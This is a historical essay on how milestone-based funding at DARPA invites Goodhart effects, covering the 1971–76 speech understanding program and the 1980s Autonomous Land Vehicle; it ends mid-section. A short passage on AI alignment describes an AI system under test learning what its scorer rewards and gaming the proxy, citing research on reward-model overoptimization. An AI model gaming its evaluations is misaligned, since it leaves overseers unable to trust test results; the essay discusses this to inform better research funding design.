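# Goodhart effects on milestones in government research programs, and what they imply for AI alignment milestones

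## How research is paid for by milestones, and what Goodhart's law says about it

Government agencies that pay for research with a practical purpose, such as a better battery or a machine that understands speech, often pay by milestone. A milestone is a stated result, with a date and a measure, on which a research team's funding or standing depends. On that date, the funder checks the result and decides whether to continue the project or stop it, which is called a go/no-go decision. Milestones let an agency steer research that its own officials do not carry out. They also give research teams a reason to work towards the measure, which is rarely exactly the same as the agency's purpose.

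Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop reflecting the goal once people are rewarded for improving the measure. It matters to AI alignment, the effort to build artificial intelligence systems that reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. An agency that paid for alignment research by milestone would face the same problem as older research programs, probably in a worse form. The record of those programs is the best evidence available on what goes wrong and what helps.

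### How a DARPA program runs

The best-known user of milestones is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. DARPA has no laboratories of its own and pays companies, universities and other laboratories, which it calls performers, to do the research. *A Case Study on DARPA* (Yerger, 2024) puts its budget at about $3.5 billion a year and its core staff at roughly 100 program managers, who design programs, set their milestones and judge them. In 2020 industry received 62 percent of DARPA's funding, universities 18 percent, and federal laboratories and research centers 15 percent.

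A DARPA program starts as one manager's idea. *DARPA*, Ranka's account of five years as a program manager there, describes the questions that every proposed program has to answer, which the agency inherited from George Heilmeier, its director in the 1970s. They cover the aim, the limits of current practice, the risks, the cost and the time, and the last is which mid-term and final "exams" will show success. The manager therefore proposes the measures of success before the agency has hired anyone to do the research. The manager also needs at least one plausible technical route to the goal, and may pay for a small preliminary project, called a "seedling", to find out whether the idea deserves a full program.

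Once the agency's director approves, the manager publishes an announcement with the program's metrics, and teams submit proposals explaining how they would meet them. Ranka allowed a month for the announcement, 45 to 60 days for proposals, two months for evaluation and three for contracts, and gave the total as about six months, though those steps add up to closer to eight. Jackel (2019), in *Program Management at DARPA*, recalled receiving five to ten times as many proposals as the agency could fund. A few government employees ranked them, and the director funded them in that order until the money ran out.

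The work lasts four to six years by Ranka's account, and three to five according to the National Academies' *Government/Industry/Academic Relationships for Technology Development* (2005). DARPA's *Program Managers*, a page written partly for recruits, states that managers typically stay less than five years, so a manager may well have left before the final exam.

Under DARPA's *SBIR Sample OT for Prototypes*, a template contract, the performer receives a fixed amount for each milestone it accomplishes. Jackel described milestones that performers had to meet "for the program to continue", and Ranka compared the directors above the manager to a company board that will readily end a program if it misses its metrics. The milestones can change, since a team learns things during the program that nobody knew when the manager wrote the announcement. But under DARPA's *Other Transaction Agreement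 for Prototypes* (2025), the government owes nothing for a revised milestone until the agency has formally rewritten the payment schedule.

The manager works closely with the research teams. Jackel, who ran robotics programs, suggested improvements to the teams' robots and helped plan the tests, often on site in the mountains or the desert. A predecessor had warned him that people who depended on a manager for funding would treat the manager like a king. A manager who has spent a week watching a robot fail is hard to fool, but the person who wrote the milestone may also help a team reach it and then help decide whether the team did.

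### Why funders want milestones

Agencies use milestones partly for political reasons. DARPA spends public money with unusual freedom, and Yerger points out that taxpayers usually demand the checks that such freedom removes. Congress has restricted this freedom before. In 1972 it limited the agency to research with a direct military application, and more process and oversight followed. An agency can show a dated, numerical result to legislators who cannot judge the science themselves.

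Milestones also let a funder stop a failing project early. Ranka estimated that only 5 or 10 percent of programs meet their goals and are put into use, so much of an agency's skill lies in noticing which projects are failing. DARPA's managers can end a weak project and move its money to a better one. Yerger considers this one of the agency's advantages over the rest of government.

Ranka gave most space to another benefit of metrics, a shared direction. With a good metric, outsiders know what a solution must achieve but are free to choose how to achieve it, so teams with quite different approaches can compete, and the manager can compare them. A funder could get this benefit by publishing a metric and letting every team measure itself against it, without attaching money to the result. The trouble starts when funders tie money to the metric because they want to account for spending and cut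 off weak projects.

DARPA's culture takes some of the pressure off the manager. Ranka, a former insider, says a program has failed if the manager misunderstood the problem or chose poor goals and metrics, but not if it missed its goal because the problem was too hard. This is a view of how the agency ought to work, and it offers less relief to a performer whose next payment depends on the test.

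### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they targeted a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. They used the growth of some measure of the money supply, and each country chose the measure that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. Britain adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 many of the old relationships had broken down. Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a country had picked as its target, according to the first-person account in *Goodhart's law* (2018).

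Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." He later described this as a humorous throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis, though people now quote it as if it were a theorem.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about government statistics in the same decade. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote Campbell's law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and say it arguably came first. Campbell held that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". An American school experiment in Texarkana in about 1970 showed both effects. Contractors who stood to earn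 money from gains in pupils' test scores taught the pupils answers to questions on the final test. The scores no longer measured learning, and lesson time had been spent drilling answers.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

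These are different claims. Goodhart's is about a correlation, which tends to collapse under pressure whether or not anybody cheats. Campbell added that people have a reason to corrupt the number, and that the activity being measured also suffers. A research funder should fear this more than a bad statistic, because it damages the research itself as well as the funder's information about it. Strathern's sentence covers any measure and any target without qualification, which is too strong if taken literally. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that how badly a target fails depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, and specifically on how often that gap is enormous (the "tail" of its distribution). In their weak form of the law, pushing ever harder on the measure does nothing for the goal, and in the strong form it harms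 the goal.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects by mechanism. They start from a "regulator" who cares about a goal G, can observe only a measure M, and accepts everything for which M reaches some threshold. A funder who uses a go/no-go milestone is in the same position.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus random error (M = G + noise), so selecting for high M selects for both good work and luck. If true quality and noise follow the same bell curve, centered on zero, a team that scores 4 has, on average, a true quality of only 2. If an agency tests fifty teams once and keeps the best five, some of those five will have been lucky, and the group's average will drop at the next test. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems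 about agents that are part of the world they act on, presents it as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, using Bayesian statistics. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a funder can discount every high score by the right amount and still not know which of the five teams were lucky.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure reaches values far outside the range in which anyone had checked it. Suppose that, among existing solar cells, those more efficient in the laboratory are also more useful on a roof, so an agency sets a milestone at a record efficiency. The cells that reach it may depend on materials that break down in the rain. The agency could not have predicted this from the earlier data. *Embedded Agency* makes the same point in general terms, saying that the change in behavior is sharp and therefore hard to anticipate.

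The causal variant of Goodhart's law comes from the funder's intervention. For example, an agency might notice that its strongest teams file many patents, and make patents a milestone. The correlation is real, but it exists because good ideas produce both the strong research and the patents, so paying for patents produces more of them without improving the research.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. An EA Forum entry on Goodhart's law gives an example from research, in which a university promotes researchers by the number of their papers, so a researcher splits one paper into three incomplete ones.

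Payment by milestone is a bounty, so a funder has most reason to expect the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. Economists have formal models of such incentives, but the basic mechanism can be understood without mathematics. A funder cannot infer bad faith from a bad outcome, because a lucky test result or a fragile record-breaking cell disappoints the agency as much as deliberate gaming does, and every performer may have been honest.

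### Honest effort, gaming and misreporting

People often call anything that goes wrong with a target "gaming", which conflates three kinds of conduct. In a hypothetical case, a robot must cross a kilometer of desert by June.

The engineers might stop working on mud and snow, because the test has neither. They hide nothing, and the robot does get better at crossing deserts. Their effort is honest, but the test has shifted it toward what is measured. Or they might find out where the course runs and load the route into the robot's memory, so that it can cross without seeing anything. This is gaming, which means raising the measured result in ways that do not serve the goal, whether or not they break a rule. Or the robot might fail nine runs in ten, and the team might send the agency a video of the one that succeeded. This is misreporting, which means giving a false or selective account of the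 result.

Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, compare gaming to tax avoidance and clear-cut falsification to tax evasion. Their classic example of gaming is a Soviet magazine cartoon of the 1950s, perhaps apocryphal, in which a nail factory meets a production target set in tons by making a single gigantic nail. This is gaming rather than falsification because the factory did make the nail and broke no rule. They also warn that people disagree about what counts as gaming and what is a sensible workaround. In research, the hard cases lie between gaming and honest effort. Whether it was fair to drop the work on mud depends on what the team believed the agency wanted, which log files don't record.

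These problems need different remedies. An auditor who reads the robot's records will catch the selective video but find nothing false about the memorized route. Testing the robot on a course the team has never seen makes the memorized route useless. Neither remedy will get the team to resume its work on mud. For that, the agency has to change what it measures.

Performers and program managers can both have a motive to pass a milestone on a manipulated result. Goodhart observed that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may not intervene when they see someone manipulating the result. A program manager who needs a passed milestone to keep a program going is in the same position, and much then depends on whether the directors above ask hard questions.

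### Why AI alignment is a hard case

On July 16, 1945, the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, set off a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert in the Trinity test. Nobody could be sure beforehand that the design would work, and the explosion showed within seconds that it did. The measure was almost the same as the goal, and a bomb cannot behave differently because it is being tested. No known test settles in this way whether an AI system is aligned. Alignment includes how a system behaves when nobody is checking and in situations nobody foresaw, which a test cannot directly observe. A funder would therefore have to rely on proxies, such as how often a system refuses harmful requests or how many deliberately planted flaws a team's method can find.

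Those proxies would be heavily optimized. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects matter more as more power goes into optimizing the proxy, which makes them especially critical for AI. In any milestone program the research team optimizes for the proxy, but here the system being tested may do so too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) examined what happens when a language model trains against an automatic scorer that only approximates the quality its developers want. The researchers expected no adversarial Goodhart in their own experiments, because their models were too weak to manipulate the scorer on purpose, but they thought it entirely plausible that AI systems would one day be able to. The models of 2026 are far more capable. An alignment team could report a passed milestone in good faith and be wrong because the system had worked out what the test rewarded.

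## DARPA's Speech Understanding Research program, 1971 to 1976: a target met and then disputed

In 1971 DARPA began Speech Understanding Research, a five-year program to build a computer system that could understand people speaking in whole sentences, without pauses between words. One team met the program's written numerical target in 1976. Some DARPA managers still thought the program had failed, and the agency never funded the planned second phase.

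### The specification of 1971

The program began amid doubts about whether speech recognition deserved public money. Lawrence Roberts, who directed DARPA's computing office, wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). A National Academy of Sciences committee advised against the project. By Roberts's account, its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, called the goal impossible. Pierce had already written in a 1969 letter that speech recognition attracted money much as "schemes for turning water into gasoline" did. kube-dojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history that quotes the letter, argues that such doubts pushed DARPA to define the program precisely enough for outsiders to judge whether it had worked.

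Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the study group that wrote the target. The group first considered 10,000 words over a telephone line by 1973, but concluded that three years was too short. Its final version allowed five years and made the task much easier. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reproduces that version. The target called for a system that, by 1976, would accept many cooperative speakers of General American dialect, in a quiet room with a good microphone, after slight tuning to each voice. The system needed a vocabulary of 1,000 words, "with a highly artificial syntax and highly constrained task". It had to keep semantic error below 10 percent and run in a few times real time on a computer executing 100 million instructions per second. The group gave itself only "a moderate chance of success".

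Semantic error was a sensible measure because it was closer to what a user would care about than a count of wrong words. Kender's *An Annotated Bibliography of Natural Language and Speech Understanding Systems* (1977) summarized the group's view that the errors that counted were errors in accomplishing the task. In Carnegie Mellon's version of the task, a person asked a computer about a collection of documents, with questions such as "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" An answer counted as correct if the system produced the same database query that a perfect transcript would have produced, even if it had misheard a word.

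Kender counted 19 parameters in the specification, but few had definite values. The group did not say how many speakers were "many" or how much tuning was "slight". It also put no number on the syntax, so "highly artificial" could describe a grammar with a few dozen sentence patterns or one with thousands.

Some of the people who wrote the target, and so helped set its difficulty, worked for organizations that had to meet it. Newell and another member, Raj Reddy, came from Carnegie Mellon, and William Woods came from the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN). DARPA later paid both organizations to build systems, along with SRI, the System Development Corporation (SDC) and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The overlap isn't evidence of bad faith, because few other people in 1971 knew enough to write a realistic target. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years, and intended to follow this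 with five more.

### What the teams showed in 1976

Harpy was the more successful of the two systems Carnegie Mellon had ready by September 1976. Its builders made a single network of 15,000 nodes from the grammar, the possible pronunciations of every word, and the rules for how neighboring words run together. Each path through the network was a permitted sentence. Harpy worked through the recorded sound from start to finish, compared it with many paths at once, and dropped any path whose score fell too far below the best. Harpy could choose only sentences that the grammar allowed, so a restrictive grammar ruled out most possible mistakes in advance.

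Hearsay-II, the other system, had separate programs for syllables, words, phrases and so on. These programs wrote their hypotheses to a shared database called a blackboard, where other programs could extend or combine them. This design was more flexible than Harpy's single network but slower.

Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, reprinted a comparison of four systems at the official end of the program. It includes each grammar's branching factor, the average number of words the grammar allows next at any point in a sentence.

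| System | Builder | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Test sentences | Semantic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 1,011 words | 33 | 184 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 1,011 words | 33 and 46 | 22 | 9% and 26% |
| HWIM | BBN | 1,097 words | 196 | 124 | 56% |
| SDC system | SDC | 1,000 words | 105 | 54 | 76% |

The National Research Council wrote that nobody ever tested the system that SRI and SDC were developing together. This seems to be true only of SRI's part, which ran with a simulated front end in place of real speech.

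Harpy met the specification on almost any reading. It understood three men and two women, and it used about 28 million computer instructions per second of speech, when the target allowed about 300 million. It made about nine mistakes in 184 sentences, or 5 percent, and luck is unlikely to explain a result that far below the 10 percent limit. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the summary report of the program's steering committee, gives Harpy 91 percent accuracy on whole sentences, so it would probably have narrowly met the limit on that stricter measure too.

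The figures for Hearsay-II are less solid. On the grammar that Harpy used, Reddy reported 16 percent semantic error in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, while Erman and colleagues reported 9 percent. Both reported 26 percent on the harder grammar. Reddy's figures came from about 100 sentences of training data. Erman and colleagues described a similar test, from the end of 1976, on 22 sentences that were new to the system. A system would normally do better on its training data, so the difference most likely comes from the small size of the second test, in which 9 percent is two mistakes and a third would have raised the error to 14 percent. Hearsay-II met the error target by Erman and colleagues' count and clearly missed it by Reddy's, and 22 sentences are too few to decide between them.

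The grammar made a larger difference than the choice of test sentences. Hearsay-II's error rate rose from 9 or 16 percent to 26 percent when its builders gave it a harder grammar with the same 1,011 words. The 1971 target fixed the number of words and left the grammar to the teams, so Carnegie Mellon could submit either version of the task for the same milestone.

### Why 1,000 words can be easy or hard

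Suppose two systems each have a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The first answers questions about train times, and its grammar allows about 10 possible next words at each point. The second takes dictated letters, and its grammar allows about 100. A seven-word sentence can take about 10 million forms in the first task and about 100 trillion in the second.

The same recognizer could pass DARPA's 10 percent test on the first task and fail badly on the second, although the specification would have described both as 1,000 words with an artificial syntax. This example assumes that in both tasks each wrong candidate has one chance in a thousand of sounding more like the recording than the right word does, and that a single wrong word spoils the sentence. The first task has 9 wrong candidates for each of seven words, or 63 chances of error, so the recognizer fails on about 6 percent of sentences. The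 second has 99 wrong candidates per word, or 693 chances, so it fails on 50 percent.

The arithmetic is only approximate because real words are not equally confusable, but an experiment on Hearsay-II gave a similar result. Erman and colleagues ran 34 sentences under several vocabularies and grammars. With the simplest grammar, expanding the vocabulary from 250 words to 1,011 raised the semantic error from 5.9 to 11.8 percent, or from two sentences to four. Keeping the vocabulary at 250 words and loosening the grammar raised it from 5.9 to 20.6 percent, or from two sentences to seven. The counts are small, but loosening the grammar raised the error more than quadrupling the vocabulary did.

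The branching factor treats every permitted word alike, although people say some words far more often than others. Perplexity accounts for this difference. It is the number of equally likely next words that would leave a listener as uncertain as the real choice does, or 2 to the power H, where H is the average uncertainty per word in bits. If ten words can come next and all are equally likely, the perplexity is 10. If one of the ten occurs 91 percent of the time and the other nine 1 percent each, the branching factor is still 10, but the perplexity is only about 1.6, because a listener can usually guess the next word.

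Lalit Bahl, Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer, who worked on speech recognition at IBM without DARPA money, used perplexity to describe the difficulty of a task in a paper of 1983. They wrote that vocabulary size on its own was "practically useless as a measure of difficulty", in a passage that kube-dojo quotes. Their own test language had a vocabulary of several hundred words and a perplexity of 7.27, so at a typical point in a sentence the recognizer faced about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven words. Adding another thousand words would hardly matter if the grammar seldom allowed them. The IBM group also ran its system on Carnegie Mellon's task, because that was the task on which the university had met DARPA's specification. (Perplexity now has much wider uses, and in 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed it as a yardstick for limiting AI capability.)

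Speech researchers were not yet using perplexity in 1971, so Newell's group could not have written it into its target. The group could have specified a branching factor, but it would have had to define the term carefully. Erman and colleagues give a branching factor of 10 in one table and 33 in another for what appears to be the same grammar. They also report that, in the test sentences, an average of 40 words could follow at each point, with a maximum of 292. In about 1980, they wrote that there was still no agreed method for adjusting scores for the difficulty of the task.

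This makes it hard to say which team had built the best recognizer. BBN's HWIM helped with travel planning, under a grammar with a branching factor six times Harpy's, and it ran without training sentences from its speakers, whereas Harpy had 20 from each. HWIM's 56 percent error might reflect a worse system, a harder task, or both. Branching factor doesn't fully explain the differences in error, since SDC's system did worse than HWIM with a branching factor about half HWIM's. Only Harpy and Hearsay-II ran on the same task and the same test data, and Harpy was clearly better. Erman and colleagues attributed Harpy's lead partly to more thorough debugging and tuning. Both Hearsay-II and HWIM had undergone major reorganizations shortly before the deadline.

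### The dispute

DARPA and the teams had not worked out the details of testing when the program started. The National Research Council reports that this led to controversy, inside the agency and among AI researchers, over how the tests had been handled. Some researchers, including DARPA's research managers, believed the program had missed its objectives. DARPA ended the program without the planned second phase.

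Participants judged the program more kindly. Reddy called it one of the few five-year predictions in AI research that came true on time and within budget. J.C.R. Licklider, a former head of DARPA's computing office, later said it had met its main objectives. Both had sat on the group that wrote those objectives, and Reddy had led the work at Carnegie Mellon, so neither was neutral. But the test results support them on the narrow question of whether a system met the 1971 specification.

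Licklider also offered an explanation for the cancellation, saying that the program had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". He may have had Harpy's speed in mind. Harpy beat the speed target tenfold, but the target allowed for a computer executing 100 million instructions per second, on which Harpy would have easily kept up with a speaker. Carnegie Mellon's machine executed about 0.35 million, and on it Harpy took 80 times as long to understand a sentence as a person took to say it. An official who came to see Harpy answer questions about a library catalog would have waited about three and a half minutes for it to understand a question lasting 2.6 seconds, the average length in one test of Hearsay-II. The university put the cost at about five dollars a sentence.

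Roberts had wanted a system that recognized 10,000 words from any speaker, but the specification gave up most of that aim before the work began. Reddy's own results suggest how much easier the concessions made the task. Harpy got 2 percent of the words wrong when recognizing strings of spoken digits. Its errors rose to 7 percent with sound templates meant to suit any speaker, and to as much as 11 percent over the telephone. A manager who still held to Roberts's aim could accept every number in the 1976 results and think that the program had fallen well short.

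In 1985 the computer scientist Mark Stefik drew another lesson from the program's end, that it is dangerous to impose short-term goals and milestones too early on an undeveloped field. The National Research Council repeats his point. He has a point, because researchers who cannot yet measure the difficulty of their tasks are likely to choose a poor target. But five years was not especially short, and Hearsay-II's first complete version, in January 1976, got more than 90 percent of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words. By September the team had rebuilt it and brought it close to the target, probably in part because of the deadline.

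Accounts differ on how much harm the cancellation did. kube-dojo describes a funding winter for speech recognition in the United States that lasted until about 1986. But at a government symposium in December 1977, the Navy's Mike Curran said government and industry funding was growing despite the program's end, though it was moving from basic research to engineering (Breaux, Curran and Huff, *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application*, 1977). Both accounts could be right, since a boom in products for narrow uses would not have paid for work on open-ended speech.

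### Gaming or an incomplete specification

In Carnegie Mellon's defense, DARPA's specification openly allowed every team to use an artificial syntax and a constrained task. The university therefore broke no rule, but a team can game a target without breaking rules. So it also matters why the team chose its grammar and whether the work was useful for anything except the test.

There are some grounds for suspicion, because Carnegie Mellon had grammars of several levels of difficulty for its document task, and Harpy's 5 percent error rate came from an easy one. Harpy's design also took full advantage of the restricted grammar by storing every permitted sentence in advance. Erman and colleagues considered this excellent for a simple, tightly constrained language, but they expected trouble extending it to tasks that needed more complex knowledge. They also noted that IBM's speech group had chosen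 goals that left little room for such constraints.

I would put more weight on the evidence the other way, and the first piece of it is openness.

 

Carnegie Mellon published its grammar's branching factor and Hearsay-II's much worse result on a harder grammar. A team trying to hide an easy test would have had little reason to do so. Carnegie Mellon had also based the grammar on a study of how people phrase such requests, so the sentences were restricted but not absurd.

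The program's methods also lasted. Reddy, in *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, placed Harpy and Hearsay in the line of work that led to Sphinx, which in 1987 could recognize continuous, large-vocabulary speech from any speaker. According to kube-dojo, Sphinx combined Harpy's network search with hidden Markov models, which use recorded speech to estimate how likely each sound is to follow another. Researchers in other fields adopted Hearsay-II's blackboard. Holmes (1992), in *Natural Language Processing In Speech Understanding Systems*, reports a later argument that the program had done more for artificial intelligence than for speech science.

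This is better evidence for the program than for its milestone. James Baker, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had brought hidden Markov models into the program with an earlier system called Dragon, which was accurate for its time but very slow. Harpy kept Dragon's network but dropped the probabilities for moving from one state to the next. Those probabilities returned in the statistical systems of the 1980s, and Baker and his wife Janet founded Dragon Systems, which was selling a 23,000-word dictation program by 1997. The 1976 test rewarded a fast search through a small language and gave no credit for a method that would do better once computers were faster and recorded speech was plentiful.

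On balance, this was a case of incomplete specification. The research teams worked towards the target they were given, reported how they reached it, and produced techniques that stayed in use after the test. But a less honest team could have passed by shrinking its grammar until its error rate was low enough, and DARPA had no rule against this. The agency also had no good way to reward BBN for attempting a harder task.

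Newell's group recommended part of the remedy, high-quality public data, in its 1971 report, and warned that without it nobody would be able to understand the teams' claims. Five years later, according to Kender, Reddy found that there was still little common data and that comparisons were difficult. Testing all the systems on the same unseen sentences, under a grammar that DARPA had chosen, would have settled most of the argument. When DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance.

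## DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle, 1984 to 1988: demonstrations that crowded out research

The Autonomous Land Vehicle was an eight-wheeled robot, about the size of a delivery van, that the aerospace company Martin Marietta built for DARPA in the 1980s. It had to drive itself, using a camera and on-board computers, in demonstrations whose dates and speeds DARPA had set in advance. It passed most of them, but DARPA dropped the milestones in late 1987 after researchers complained that the demonstrations were taking effort that should have gone into better computer vision.

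### Why the program had dates

The Autonomous Land Vehicle was part of Strategic Computing, a DARPA program that spent about $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, traces the program's milestones to a disagreement between two officials.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drafted the first plan in 1982. He wanted to fund microchips, computer design and artificial intelligence, and trusted that military uses would follow, but he would not say which uses or when. He liked to compare the work to the Lewis and Clark expedition, whose leaders could not have said beforehand what they would find. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed in the research too, but he had to get the money from Congress. Members and their aides told him in private that they liked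 the idea, but that getting $600 or $700 million in new money would take a clear, hard-hitting proposal. Cooper wanted machines that a general could picture, with target dates and benchmarks along the way.

In September 1983, while Kahn was in the hospital, Cooper had a newly hired computer scientist, Lynn Conway, rewrite the plan around three military applications: an assistant for fighter pilots, a planning system for naval commanders, and a vehicle that could scout a battlefield without a crew. Kahn agreed under pressure to supply the timelines, which he got by asking researchers where their fields might be in five or ten years. He insisted that the document name no author.

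Besides his political argument, Cooper expected a demanding application to "pull" research forward, because researchers would have to invent whatever it lacked. But the vehicle's builders had to start work at the same time as the researchers they were supposed to rely on. DARPA estimated that the vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, when the machines of 1983 managed 30 or 40 million. Martin Marietta won its contract, worth $10.6 million over 42 months, in August 1984. The universities and companies doing the underlying vision research signed theirs later, between January 1985 and well into 1986.

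DARPA made the milestones difficult on purpose. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official behind the vehicle, and Ronald Ohlander, who managed the agency's vision research, asked experienced researchers for a reasonable schedule. Kelly thought their answers were too cautious and, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and he settled on a compromise that they still considered too hard.

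### The demonstrations

The table compares the targets Martin Marietta's engineers published in *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) with what the vehicle did. The results come from Roland and Shiman; *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 1987); and the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002).

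| Date | Target published in 1985 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km at 5 km/h, at least 75% of it by vision | 1,016 m in 1,060 seconds, 86% of it by vision |
| November 1985 | 5 km at 10 km/h, all of it by vision | Passed, with often erratic driving |
| 1986 | 20 km at 20 km/h, avoiding obstacles on the road | June: 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h. October: steered around obstacles, and reached 20 km/h on a clear stretch |
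| 1987 | 10 km across country at 5 km/h | From August: several km across country at 3.5 to 5 km/h, finishing about 75% of runs. November: a road run averaging 14 km/h |

DARPA added a demonstration to the schedule late and set it for May 1985, six months before the one planned as the first. Roland and Shiman suggest that the agency may have wanted it to coincide with congressional budget hearings. According to Lockheed Martin, Martin Marietta's successor, 80 military and academic officials attended. The rules let the vehicle drive without vision for up to a quarter of the distance. Engineers had surveyed the middle of the test road to within 15 centimeters, and the vehicle followed this stored map whenever its vision system lost the road. It did so 18 times, mostly for less than a meter.

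Martin Marietta's engineers called the run a success, and Roland and Shiman agree, although the vehicle averaged only about 3.5 km/h against a target of 5. DARPA claimed it was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. The National Research Council puts the figure at 1,000, but mentions a Japanese vehicle that followed roads at up to 30 km/h in 1977, using special hardware to track white lines. The size of the advance therefore depends on which earlier machines count as comparable.

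In November 1985 the vehicle could not use the stored map as a substitute for vision. It drove a straight stretch, took a sharp curve at 3 km/h, stopped at a T-intersection, turned around and repeated the course in the other direction. A laser scanner that measured the distance to the ground ahead helped it find the road.

The 1986 target combined high speed with obstacle avoidance, but Turk and colleagues, who worked on the vehicle, report 20 km/h only for an obstacle-free part of the road. In November 1987, the vehicle steered around plastic trash cans at no more than 8 km/h.

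The targets weren't entirely fixed either. *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985), an Army paper from the same autumn, gave the same top speeds for the three years as Martin Marietta's engineers did, but distances of 2, 5 and 5 km instead of 5, 20 and 10. The 4.5 km run of June 1986 therefore came close to the Army's 5 km target but covered less than a quarter of the company's 20 km.

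### What the schedule did to the work

The vehicle's early vision system used color to find the edge of the test road. The pavement was relatively blue and the dirt beside it relatively red, so the computer subtracted the blue part of the camera image from the red part and looked for the boundary. The method was fast, which mattered because at 5 km/h the computer had at most 3.6 seconds to turn each image into a path before the vehicle drove past the road it had already analyzed. But the National Research Council notes that engineers had to adjust the method by hand for different roads and conditions.

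Driving by sight was far harder than Martin Marietta or Kelly had expected. The system behaved differently from one day to the next. Trucks tracked dirt onto the pavement, and the vehicle misidentified it as the roadside. In the fall, low sunlight glittered on pebbles in the road surface and caused more errors. The engineers also found that no single program worked on every road. One that assumed the road was flat ran quickly but failed on hills. A second handled hills but not curves, and a third handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

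Martin Marietta had about six months between demonstrations to work on a problem that a research group might have spent a year on. From December 1985, DARPA added a yearly preview of the technology planned for the next demonstration. The team began preparing for the June 1986 demonstration that same December. In the last two months it ran more than 400 tests, including 60 runs over the whole track, and the vehicle's engine had worn out before the end of the year.

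Under this pressure the engineers chose safe, existing technology and built what the next milestone required. After the first demonstration, they concluded that they had wasted too much time on work that did not contribute to it. An observer from BDM, a company that supported the program, worried that they were cutting corners, for example by using the flat-road program. Another contractor, Advanced Decision Systems, could not test its obstacle-avoidance software in a parking lot because the software worked only on roads.

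Outside researchers suffered most. DARPA had intended the vehicle as a test bed for universities' experimental vision programs, but an experiment took up time and might contribute nothing to the next demonstration. The emphasis on speed also discouraged work better done slowly, such as finding the best way to divide an image into regions. Chuck Thorpe, who led the road-following work at Carnegie Mellon University, feared that the program's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos".

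Martin Marietta's own engineers, Lowrie and colleagues, wrote in 1985 that the first two demonstrations had needed no major breakthroughs but that the next two would. They warned that the program would become "shortsighted" and fail to develop the technology for later demonstrations unless research stayed focused on long-range problems.

Little of this was gaming, and there is no sign of misreporting. DARPA had allowed the stored map of May 1985 in the rules, although it looks like a trick, and withdrew it after one demonstration. The flat-road program is harder to classify because it raised the vehicle's speed on the test track without bringing it much closer to driving elsewhere. For the most part, the engineers worked honestly on what DARPA measured and neglected the rest, as economists' multitask model of incentives predicts.

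DARPA's officials had little reason to slow the schedule. The vehicle was the showpiece of Strategic Computing, and Kelly issued news releases and invited reporters to watch it drive. Roland and Shiman conclude that it "simply could not be allowed to fail", because a public failure would have hurt the whole program's standing with Congress. The official who had pushed for hard milestones therefore also needed the vehicle to pass them.

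### Kanade's criticism and the end of the program

On November 6, 1987, the day after a successful demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met at the test site near Denver to decide what the vehicle should do next. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven". He argued that DARPA had set the requirements without regard to the state of research. Martin Marietta spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques to put together for a demonstration, rather than integrating what Strategic Computing's researchers were developing.

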